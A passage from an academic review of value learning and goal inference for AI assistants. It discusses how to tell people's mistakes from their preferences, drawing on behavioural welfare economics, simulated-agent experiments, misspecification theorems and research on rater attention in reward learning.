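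But the table contains many such sequences, and they may end in different answers. The person may choose exercise if the last friend to speak runs marathons, but rest and television if that friend has just recovered from exhaustion. Both answers belong to the same policy, so the policy cannot determine which one the assistant should use. Whoever picks h decides which of the person's responses override the others, and choosing an error model involves much the same decision.

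Small differences in conditions can affect what people choose, even when they choose well in advance. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Choosing a snack takes seconds, so the experiment doesn't show whether such effects would survive a month of reflection.

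Another commenter on Christiano's essay proposes letting people help choose the conditions. Experimenters would give them progressively more information about the outcomes of their actions and more time to deliberate, including time to consider which information deserves attention. An AI would then extrapolate the trend to a person with unlimited information and time. The commenter is unsure whether the result would be a reasonable representation of what the person wants, in Christiano's sense, but thinks it could still solve the full problem.

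This is the best answer to the objection that the designer's judgment has only moved. If people who start from different conditions reach similar answers, the designer's choice of conditions hardly matters. Researchers could partly test whether the answers converge by varying the order and source of the information. If the answers diverge, somebody has to choose among them. The AI would also have to extrapolate a value beyond its data, because no experiment can reach the limit itself. Armstrong works on this extrapolation problem.

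Deliberation may also change what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, accepts informed preferences as a partial solution when people are discovering facts or learning about their own desires, but argues that they do not settle cases in which the values themselves change. Someone may practise an art to appreciate it better, or come to accept an oppressive situation because nothing else is available. The later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones. After a month of exercise, the person in the example might prefer it because they have discovered what they always wanted, or because the month has changed what they want. A designer who counts the second case as progress is judging which changes are legitimate.

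A different commenter points out that people hide some of their desires, in speech as well as in action. Deliberation of any length will miss a desire that the person would never admit to. The commenter thinks looking inside the brain would be a more natural way to find it, but another commenter doubts that such a desire is always a real goal that a machine should serve.

### Values that matter for avoiding catastrophe

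The commenter who proposes extrapolation also suggests that an AI could infer much less. It might need to know only the values relevant to actions that could cause a catastrophe or take away people's control over their future. A fairly simple description of a few human cognitive limitations might then remove most of the risk. The AI would still not know whether people would prefer a new city to be more like New York or Jakarta, but people could survive a mistake about that.

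This proposal reduces but does not remove the need to separate errors from values. The designers would still have to describe some human limitations, and to assume that people who seem to be trying to stay alive are not trying to die and failing. Someone would also have to decide what counts as losing control. For example, a person who hands all their finances to a machine might be giving up their independence or avoiding paperwork.

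People agree far more about what counts as a disaster than about what makes a good evening or a good city, so the proposal's normative assumptions are much less contested. However, the AI learns nothing about whether to recommend television or exercise. That limitation may be acceptable in a safety measure, but it makes the proposal less useful to someone who wants an assistant.

### Ranking options by choices alone

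Welfare economists usually treat whatever people choose as better for them, which gives no clear guidance when those choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, still base welfare on choices but do not try to infer the goals behind them. On their view, choices should guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision by the set of available options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the choice setting that may affect what people do but that the planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples include the default option, how the alternatives are presented and when the person decides. Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when both are available, whatever the other options and the ancillary condition.

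Suppose someone can spend an evening watching television, exercising or scrolling through their phone. On some days they commit to one of these in the morning, and on others they decide in the evening, when the next episode is about to start.

| Options available | Choice in the morning | Choice in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Television or exercise | Exercise | Television |
| Television or phone | Television | Television |
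| Exercise or phone | Exercise | Exercise |
| All three | Exercise | Television |

The person never chooses the phone when television or exercise is available, so P* ranks both above the phone. It does not rank television against exercise, because the person picks exercise over television in the morning and the reverse in the evening. An assistant following P* could steer the person away from the phone but would have no basis for choosing between the other two.

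Framing effects can leave large gaps of this kind. Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said what they would sell it back for. The median value was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers. If one person held both valuations, P* would rank the mug above $3 and $8 above the mug, but would not rank the mug against $5.

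The criterion never ranks options in a circle, a property that any welfare ranking needs. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. When all three were available, a would rule out choosing b, b would rule out choosing c, and c would rule out choosing a. But the person has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. The same holds for any number of options, provided the record includes the person's choice from the whole group.

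Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice. A criterion that never overrules a choice must therefore leave television and exercise unranked, as P* does. Further evidence cannot help P* rank them, because observing the person in new conditions can remove rankings from P* but never add any. If a doctor's waiting room turned out to make people prefer their phones to exercise, P* would no longer rank exercise above the phone either.

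This matters little when choices contain few inconsistencies, since Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the standard one as the inconsistencies shrink. But if the inconsistencies are severe, the criterion may leave almost every option unranked, and an assistant could then justify nearly any recommendation, or none.

### Choices that do not count

To apply the criterion, an analyst must first decide which features belong to the options and which are ancillary conditions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would change if a planner made the choice on the person's behalf. A car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The moment at which the person decides is an ancillary condition, because it would mean something different if a planner were deciding. By this test, the comfort of the sofa is part of an evening of television, while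 the countdown to the next episode is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere, and say that their framework at least identifies the source of such disagreements.

Ranking more options requires a larger judgment, because the proposal allows an analyst to exclude some choices as "suspect". In the television table, excluding the evening choices ranks exercise above television, and excluding the morning choices reverses the ranking. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the exclusion alone determines what an assistant should recommend.

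Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same conflict in general terms and conclude that choice patterns alone cannot resolve it. They note that some people argue that choices made in advance are better guides because temptation is absent, while others argue that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

Letting the person decide which of their choices should count does not resolve the problem either. If they decide before the evening, they are again choosing while the reward is still distant, so the decision cannot neutrally settle whether such choices deserve more weight. An analyst could ask the person to choose how to make that decision, but the same question would arise about the new choice, and so on indefinitely. The proposal to let people deliberate about the conditions under which they deliberate faces a similar regress.

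Counting choices does not separate errors from values either. A rule that follows a person's usual choice and ignores the exceptions would favour television if they watch it on 8 evenings out of 10. But the result depends on what is counted, since the same person may make a hundred plans to exercise for every evening of television. The exceptions may also come from rare conditions in which the person thinks most clearly.

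Bernheim and Rangel's preferred test is whether the person understood which options were available. In one example, American visitors to Britain look only to the left before crossing and step in front of traffic from the right. These pedestrians do not see the danger, so an analyst should exclude that choice and look at what they do when they notice the traffic. In another example, someone chooses x after hearing the alternatives described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the analyst should rely on x. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect.

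This is a strong reply to the objection that the judgment has only moved. It limits the judgment to how people process information, which psychologists and neuroscientists can often provide evidence about. Analysts can also report how their conclusions would change if they included a disputed choice. Excluding a choice because the person was misinformed still requires a normative assumption, but hardly anyone would reject it in the pedestrian case.

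The reply is weaker for someone who knows exactly how they will feel after another episode and watches it anyway. Bernheim and Rangel extend their test to drug addiction by arguing that repeated use damages a brain system that forecasts rewards, so an addict's choices near reminders of the drug rest on faulty information. Neuroscientists can describe what that system does, but calling the result a malfunction requires a view of what the system ought to do. An analyst who applied the same reasoning to a countdown on a television screen would make a much more contested judgment.

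### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues think that excluding suspect choices brings Bernheim and Rangel close to preference purification. Its supporters try to work out what people would choose with full information and attention, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and treat those choices as people's real preferences. According to Infante and colleagues, this assumes an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. The decomposition used in goal inference has a similar structure, with the reward function corresponding to the agent's wishes and the planner's flaws to the shell.

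They object that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow reflection, but there is no obvious reason to expect reflection alone to produce the complete set of preferences the inner agent would need. The automatic processes evolved earlier, and reflection may have developed to support them.

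Infante and colleagues illustrate this with Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is identical to Joe except that he has unlimited memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not determine which is better overall, he may follow his inclination and take the more prominent one. They find no principle of sound reasoning that this would violate. In that case, removing all of Joe's limitations would not uncover a hidden preference for either food.

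The example is persuasive for close choices between goods that are hard to compare. It does not show that people have no stable goals, and Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. It also does not show that watching television in the evening is always like Joe's choice of food, since someone with unlimited self-control might well spend their evenings differently.

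Supporters of purification can also give up the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reach their preferences, from structural rationality, which concerns whether those preferences fit together. It argues that a structural account makes sense of purification without an inner agent. An economist could then look for a consistent set of preferences without claiming that some part of the person already holds them. However, consistency alone may leave several candidates, since always valuing the mug at $3.12 would be as consistent as always valuing it at $7.12.

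*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* compares the main approaches by the axiom each uses to infer welfare from behaviour. One group assumes that what is good for a person does not depend on context. The other relies on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices determine what is good for them. On this account, economists who disagree about the same choices may be disagreeing about which axiom to adopt, which the choices cannot settle.

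Bernheim and Rangel can also reply that they never claim to recover true preferences. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that their framework survives Sugden's criticism once economists rethink why an anti-paternalist welfare measure should rely on people's choices. Joe's case supports part of this defence. If he takes whichever food is more prominent, P* leaves cake and fruit unranked, which is the right result if he has no preference between them. Sugden's criticism is stronger when analysts exclude some of Joe's choices.

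### Widening opportunities

Sugden avoids ranking Joe's options. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. A cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that offers only fruit, whichever he would pick and for whatever reason. Sugden also has a political objection to purification. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, quotes his worry that it appeals to people hostile to economic freedom.

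A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests a similar rule for AI. When a person's preference is undefined or very uncertain, the AI would try to increase the person's ability to act for themselves, even if this predictably satisfied their preferences less well. In the television example, an assistant could find a nearby exercise class and show the person how to turn off autoplay, without recommending either.

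Both proposals require a judgment about which opportunities matter, though neither requires a list of mistakes. Adding fruit to a menu of cake clearly widens the choice. If fruit replaces the cake, neither menu contains the other, so comparing them requires a view of what the options are worth. People also sometimes want fewer options, as when a smoker asks a friend to hide the cigarettes. Defenders of opportunity can count the ability to make this request as an opportunity, but the friend still has to decide what to do when the smoker asks for the cigarettes back.

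Sugden's best answer is that he is looking for arrangements that people could each agree to for their own benefit, not trying to measure welfare. Sugden (2021) argues that, under this contractarian approach, opportunity comes before welfare and before particular parts of well-being such as health. The judgment then lies in adopting the approach, and he states it openly. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, rejects Sugden's criticisms and argues that his alternative has its own limitations.

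Opportunity is also an incomplete guide for a machine that has to act. A cafeteria manager can offer both foods but must still put one at the front of the counter, and an assistant that lists several ways to spend an evening must mention one first.

### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. Some developers already write rules for how their models should behave.

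Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much current training already works this way, although its developers describe it as learning human preferences. The people who rate a chatbot's answers are usually judging whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than saying what they personally want. A dog-show judge similarly assesses how well a dog meets its breed standard. The ratings are evidence about a standard, so there is no need to suppose that the developers are recovering anyone's reward function.

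On this account, a good assistant does not assume that it knows what a person values or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. It recognises that some options may be impossible to compare, and when a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It lets people's values change but does not manipulate them, and it considers other people's interests. For example, it could tell someone they have watched television on 8 of the last 10 evenings, ask whether they are happy with that, and accept either answer.

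This avoids much, but not all, of the need to identify errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and they suggest giving it detailed models of human decision-making to do so. They also say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and that if someone wishes harm out of anger, an assistant might dissuade them from acting against their better nature. To do this, the assistant has to treat the anger as a lapse and the better nature as what the person values. Another observer might say the anger was sincere and the person's usual restraint was only fear of the consequences.

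An assistant that maximises an inferred reward function will pursue a mistaken inference as far as it can, but one whose role requires it to ask, explain and leave the decision to the user gives them a chance to correct it. A role also comes with a fairly short list of constraints, which people can discuss and revise more easily than an estimate of everything someone wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the norms themselves need justification, and look for it in fair agreement among the people affected. They do not settle what makes an agreement fair. It might be enough that everyone benefits compared with a fair starting point, but they lean towards a stricter test, on which the standards must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Deciding what a good assistant should do then depends partly on deciding which objections are reasonable.

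They answer that people can agree on standards of conduct more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. When a system has little effect on others, people who disagree can each use one that follows their own norms. Disagreement is more serious when a system harms others, but they hope that people would still negotiate minimum safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes.

Where no actual agreement exists, the proposal is to follow the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. This avoids bargaining over every case, and some reliance on hypothetical agreement is unavoidable because no real contract covers everything. But predicting such an agreement requires assumptions about what the parties would know and how much bargaining power each would have. Different assumptions can produce different norms, just as different conditions of deliberation can produce different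 answers about how to spend an evening.

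## How well explicit models of human error recover goals

Even an assistant with a well-defined role has to learn what its user wants, which requires a model of how the user makes decisions. Nobody expects that model to be exactly right, so whether goal inference works in practice depends on how wrong the model can be before the inferred goals become useless. Researchers tested this between 2015 and 2022, mostly on simulated agents, and work from 2026 examines the same problem in the ratings used to train chatbots. In each study, someone decided by hand what counted as a mistake.

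### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues built an early model in which lapses come from false beliefs and temptation instead of random noise. Their simulated agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a donut shop.

The agents discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, multiplying a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and steps of one day, an agent offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values the later payment at 110/2 = $55 and takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth 100/31 ≈ $3.23 and 110/32 ≈ $3.44, so the agent prefers the larger one, but when the thirtieth day arrives it will take the $100 instead.

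A naive agent does not foresee this change. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

An algorithm given only Alice's walk has to infer her tastes, beliefs, discounting and random noise together. If she is naive and not just acting at random, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she headed for it, but not much more, because she stopped for donuts on the way.

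One test used three walks by the same agent, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the walk that ended there included a detour that makes sense as a way to avoid temptation.

The walks were invented, so there was no real preference to check the model's inference against. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points either way, which includes an even split. The result is better evidence that people do not simply count visits than that most people agree with the model. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of a single walk. One participant suggested that the walker did not know about the nearer donut shop. The three most common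 kinds of explanation were also the three that the model scored highest, and false beliefs and plain preferences came up more often than temptation.

The judgment made by hand here is that the agent wants the reward before discounting, and that the discounting is an error. Bernheim and Rangel reported the opposite view, that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Someone who held that view could accept every number the algorithm produced and still recommend the donut shop to Alice. Evans and colleagues listed finding a standard other than people's own inferences as a priority.

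### Learning the errors from data

A researcher who lists the possible biases in advance may leave out the one that matters. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, instead tried to learn the whole planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network until it reproduces the observed behaviour. A similar procedure can then search for rewards that make the trained network act like the demonstrator.

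Any reward function can fit any policy if nothing is assumed about how the demonstrator plans, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and either that they knew the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator was close to optimal. To apply the near-optimality assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then let the demonstrator's data move it away from optimal behaviour.

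They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in random 14-by-14 mazes, with 8,000 demonstrations for each kind. Some demonstrators were naive or sophisticated about temptation, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The score is the share of the available reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function.

| Where the planner came from | Average share of available reward |
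|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, with known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, without either assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the planner gained 7 to 10 points over the Boltzmann assumption, but the network was an imperfect planner. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward and the learned planners recovered 87 to 89 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imperfect planning is much larger than the benefit of learning, although on average the two were about the same size.

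Their detailed results give a better reason for caution. For the five biased demonstrators that made no random errors, the exact calculation recovered 95 per cent on average despite ignoring the bias, compared with 87 per cent for the learned planners. For the six demonstrators with random errors, it recovered only 48 per cent. In these mazes, random errors hurt recovery far more than bias did. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased demonstrator usually ends up at the best square anyway, and knowing that square is almost enough to do well. The same inference can fail for people, who may spend most evenings watching television without valuing it most.

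The version of the network in the table's bottom row, which made neither assumption, predicted the demonstrators' actions better than any other version. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted about 72 per cent of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. A researcher who chose between error models by their predictions would therefore have picked this one, even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless to anyone who pursued them.

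The assumptions that made the other versions work are modest. Most people would accept that someone walking through a maze is roughly trying to get somewhere good. It is harder to accept that people plan in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, since people probably have different biases in different domains.

### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

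Many mistakes, such as leaving the house without keys, come from not thinking far enough ahead. Boltzmann rationality models these mistakes poorly because it assumes that a person has worked out the consequences of every option and then chosen among them with some noise.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models mistakes as the result of limited planning. The agent searches for a plan until a randomly drawn search budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, and extends or drops them as the agent moves.

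One of their test problems is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. An agent may use its only key on the first door on the way to the gem it wants, then find a second door it cannot open. A planner that searched only a few steps ahead could easily make this mistake, so the observer can infer which gem the agent wanted even though the agent will never reach it.

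The comparison with Boltzmann rationality is less one-sided than the overall result suggests. The table shows the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal highest after seeing three quarters of the agent's moves. In the last column, the Boltzmann method received the agent's routes in advance, so it could focus its calculations on the relevant situations.

| Problem and number of possible goals | Limited planner | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with routes in advance |
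|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems behind doors, 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The scores of 33 and 5 per cent are no better than guessing, largely because the ordinary Boltzmann method could not finish its calculations. When it could finish them, it identified the right goal more often than the limited planner on all four problems. The limited planner could still run as events unfolded, and after a quarter of the moves it was ahead on three of the four problems. But much of its success comes from needing less computation, which is little evidence that its account of error is more accurate.

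The non-optimal agents in this comparison also planned exactly as the observer assumed, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran further tests with other kinds of agent and with five people, who each produced 30 recordings. The method identified the goal in 79 per cent of the human recordings with gems and 73 per cent of those with blocks. An approximate error model was thus good enough to pick one goal from a list of three or five. However, the researchers put only sensible goals on the list, so the method could not infer that someone in the maze had wanted to waste a key.

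*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two more kinds of mistake. Its agent can confuse its goal with a similar one, or slip while carrying out a good plan. In one example, the agent tries to spell "pear" with lettered blocks and builds "paer". A Boltzmann observer shifts towards "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer", whereas people recognise a misspelling and stay with "pear".

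The researchers compared their model's guesses with those of 18 people watching the gem maze and 27 watching the blocks. The correlations were 0.87 and 0.86, higher than for versions of the model with one kind of mistake removed. Simpler models matched people slightly better on some subsets, such as slips in the gem maze. The researchers had tuned every model to agree with people as closely as possible, so the correlations measure agreement with human observers, not how often the people or the models were right.

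Participants could often tell what the block-stacking agent was trying to spell without being able to explain what had gone wrong. When the agent had made a mistake, 70 per cent of them noticed one, but they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. There were only five words to choose from, so an observer did not need a precise model of the error to infer the goal.

### When errors carry information

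Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's errors can make the evidence about their goals clearer, provided that the observer knows what kind of errors they are.

Suppose someone values television more than exercise and chooses perfectly. They watch television every evening whether the difference in value is tiny or enormous, so their behaviour reveals only which activity they prefer. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 watches on 62 per cent of evenings if the difference is 0.5, 73 per cent if it is 1 and 88 per cent if it is 2, so the frequency of their lapses reveals how much more they value television.

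Chan and colleagues prove a strong version of this. In some problems with one situation, two actions and any number of candidate rewards, an observer learns nothing about the reward from the optimal policy but can identify it completely from the Boltzmann policy. However, the observer must already know β, because behaviour alone does not determine it.

Their driving simulation shows the same effect with short-sighted planning. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much they value speed. One who plans three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot. With four possible reward functions, the observer's initial uncertainty is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Watching the seven-step driver reduced it by 0.004, and the three-step driver by 0.70, about half.

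They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, made it less informative.

In the same experiments, an observer that wrongly modelled these biased agents as Boltzmann-rational often made inferences so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. In one grid, a short-sighted agent goes to a small nearby reward because it cannot see the larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

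An observer that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still beat the Boltzmann observer in many cases. So did one that assumed a different form of short-sightedness from the agent's own. This is some of the best evidence that a roughly right error model can be good enough, but "roughly right" is still a fairly demanding standard. The observer had to assume that the agent was short-sighted and not, say, fond of small rewards, and the researchers knew this was correct because they had programmed the agent that way.

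### Two theorems about nearly correct models

The experiments don't show whether a small mistake in the error model could ever cause a large mistake about goals. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it could, and also that certain conditions rule this out.

Let θ be the parameters of a reward function, and let θ\* be their true value. The person's true policy is π\*, and the observer's model of it is π̃. Both give the probability of each action for any given θ. The observer's estimate, θ̃, is the value of θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under π̃. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far apart the two policies are. It is zero when they give every action the same probability, and it grows when the model gives low probability to actions the person often takes.

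The negative result applies to any problem in which actions vary continuously, any model π̃, any dataset and any ε > 0, however small. There is always a possible person for whom every recorded action was the single most likely one, and whose policy is within ε of the model in every situation and for every θ, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ × (the largest ‖θ − θ′‖² between any two candidates).

The constant ½ seems to be a mistake. If θ runs from 0 to 1, an estimate of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. The proof does support a constant of about ¼, so an arbitrarily small flaw in the model can still cause a very large error.

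For example, suppose an observer records the fraction of one evening that a person spends exercising. The person exercises all evening, so the observer infers that they love exercise. In fact, the person dislikes exercise but has a very strong bias towards a tiny range of fractions around the recorded one. The range is so narrow that the bias hardly changes the person's overall policy. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly around the fraction the observer happened to record.

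Their positive result needs two assumptions. With the correct model, the data must single out one value of θ. And both policies must be strongly log-concave in θ, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards by at least some amount c > 0 everywhere. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π\* ‖ π̃) at θ\*].

The left side is the squared error averaged over the datasets the person might produce, and the right side is the model's error averaged over the situations the person encounters.

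With a large dataset, the observer's model fits the data best at θ̃. At the true value θ\* it fits worse by at most D, since no model can fit better on average than the person's own policy. Because the curve bends by at least c, moving a distance e from its peak lowers the fit by at least ce²/2. So ce²/2 ≤ D, which is the bound.

Log-concavity roughly requires that raising the reward for something never makes a person switch away from it and later back. Hong and colleagues found a violation even in a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

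Even when the condition holds, an observer cannot directly check that D is small, because D is measured at the true reward, which the observer doesn't know. In the example of the ten evenings, suppose that the pull of 2 is real, so the person values exercise more than television by 0.61. The plain Boltzmann model predicts television on 80 per cent of evenings when it uses the reward it has inferred, which matches the record perfectly. It would predict only 35 per cent if given the true reward, so D is about 0.42, but the observer can't see this. A better fit to behaviour therefore need not mean a smaller D, which is the improvement the theorem concerns.

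The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than their theoretical bounds. For a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs about how its moves work, the theory limits D to the size of the mistake multiplied by a constant, which is about 100,000 in their own grid (five actions, rewards up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98). In the experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew slowly as the demonstrator became more biased, whether the bias was mistaken beliefs or short-sightedness.

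They also used data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten together, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the observer inferred the players' goal.

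That goal was a single number, the position of the pad. The researchers also needed recordings of players whose landing target they already knew to build the improved models. The result therefore supports steady improvement only where such recordings exist, and there are none for the evenings at home.

### Raters who do not look closely

Recent work applies the same concerns to the raters who compare chatbots' answers. A rater may choose between two answers almost at random because they are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the standard method infers a small difference in quality in both cases.

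His model adds two quantities to the usual formula. For a given pair of answers,

log odds of choosing the first = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is how much better the first answer would seem after full consideration, β is how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and η is any default tendency, such as a preference for longer answers. The standard method assumes that η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

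Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the better answer wins a majority in every pair. Suppose that answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters pay little attention to what separates A from the others, with β = 0.1 for A against B and 0.05 for A against C, but they easily see the difference between B and C, where β = 0.5. They then choose A over each of the others 52.5 per cent of the time, and B over C 62 per cent of the time. If each pair appears equally often, B wins more comparisons in total than A, and the standard method ranks B first.

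This failure shows up in the log odds. If a single score explained every choice, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero, but here they add up to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. Xing found nonzero sums like this, beyond what chance would produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The votes don't show that attention is the cause, because pooling votes from groups of people with consistent but different tastes can also produce nonzero sums.

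A loop can show that the simple model is wrong without showing what should replace it. Xing proves that no method of analysis can separate reward, attention and default tendencies using choices alone. The pull towards television was one such default tendency.

More ratings help only if the raters are paying attention. The number needed to tell which of two answers is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many ratings. Active learning, in which an algorithm picks the most informative comparisons to show next, reduces wasted ratings, but according to Xing it cannot make up for poor attention that it does not improve. Changing the conditions under which people rate may help more, because an evaluation aid that pointed out the hidden flaw would raise β on the comparisons that matter.

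Other measurements can help too. In a dataset of perceptual judgments that recorded response times and eye movements, sensitivity to differences varied sixfold between people, and where they looked shifted their choices much as a default tendency would. Response times also carried information about the size of a difference that a single choice did not. A quick coin-flip choice and a slow one may mean different things, which can help an observer distinguish a close pair from a hidden flaw.

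The definition of Δ contains the normative assumption. Xing defines Δ by the evaluation that the principal (the person or company collecting the ratings) wants raters to apply once they have taken in all the relevant information. Few would object to this definition when an answer contains a factual error. But if a rater enjoys flattery and the company considers flattery a distraction, the enjoyment counts as a default tendency under the company's criterion and not as part of the reward.

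### What a known answer can show about people

Chan and colleagues simulated their subjects rather than collecting both behaviour and reward functions from real people, because people's reports of their reward functions might suffer from the same biases as their behaviour. An experimenter with a wrong theory of those biases would misread both, and the results would appear to confirm the theory.

Success with a simulated agent therefore shows only that, if people err the way the agent does, the method will find their goals. Such tests are still useful for ruling out methods, because an algorithm that cannot recover a goal its designers wrote down has little chance of recovering one that nobody knows. In the mazes, this kind of test showed that the network that predicted best was bad at recovering goals.

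Tests in which researchers give real people a goal are stronger, because the errors are the people's own. The Lunar Lander players, for example, misjudged gravity without a researcher's theory producing the error. However, assigning the goal removes the hardest part of the problem. Everyone agrees that a player who crashes while trying to land has made a mistake, but people disagree about whether the person on the sofa is making one, because that person might want to watch another episode. Good results on assigned tasks support using error models for driving, typing or steering a wheelchair, where Christiano already expected goal inference to work. They are only weak evidence that these models can infer how someone wants to spend an evening.

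An experiment could get closer to that case by testing advice based on error models. Researchers would fit several rival models, including the plain model and the pull model, to the same records of people's evenings. They would use each model to design an arrangement, such as turning off autoplay or suggesting a good series, then randomly assign new volunteers to the arrangements for a few months. They would choose several measures of success in advance: whether people keep the arrangement when they are free to drop it, what they choose for themselves in the morning and in the evening, and how they rate the period when it ends and a year later.

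If one arrangement did best on every measure, it would hardly matter which measure best reflects what people value, and the researchers would have evidence for the error model behind that arrangement. Volunteers might instead drop the exercise arrangement within a week and later wish they had kept it. The experiment would then have measured the conflict precisely, but someone would still have to decide which response to count.

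## What tests show about language models' picture of people

Armstrong proposes letting a language model help decide which of a person's responses to count, because he thinks the model has learned from human writing how people tell mistakes from choices. Researchers have run many experiments on language models' picture of people, but most measure only something close to this ability.

Suppose the person watches television on 8 evenings out of 10. A model that is good at predicting behaviour would forecast roughly that share, and a lower one for evenings away from the sofa. A model that interprets people as other people do would draw the same conclusion from the record as a typical observer. A model that can identify what someone would endorse would predict whether this person, after trying both kinds of evening and thinking it over, would call the television a mistake. A model can have one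 of these abilities without the others. Similarly, a casino can predict its customers' bets very accurately without knowing which customers will regret the evening, but an assistant that corrects for mistakes needs to know about the regret.

### Predicting choices between gambles

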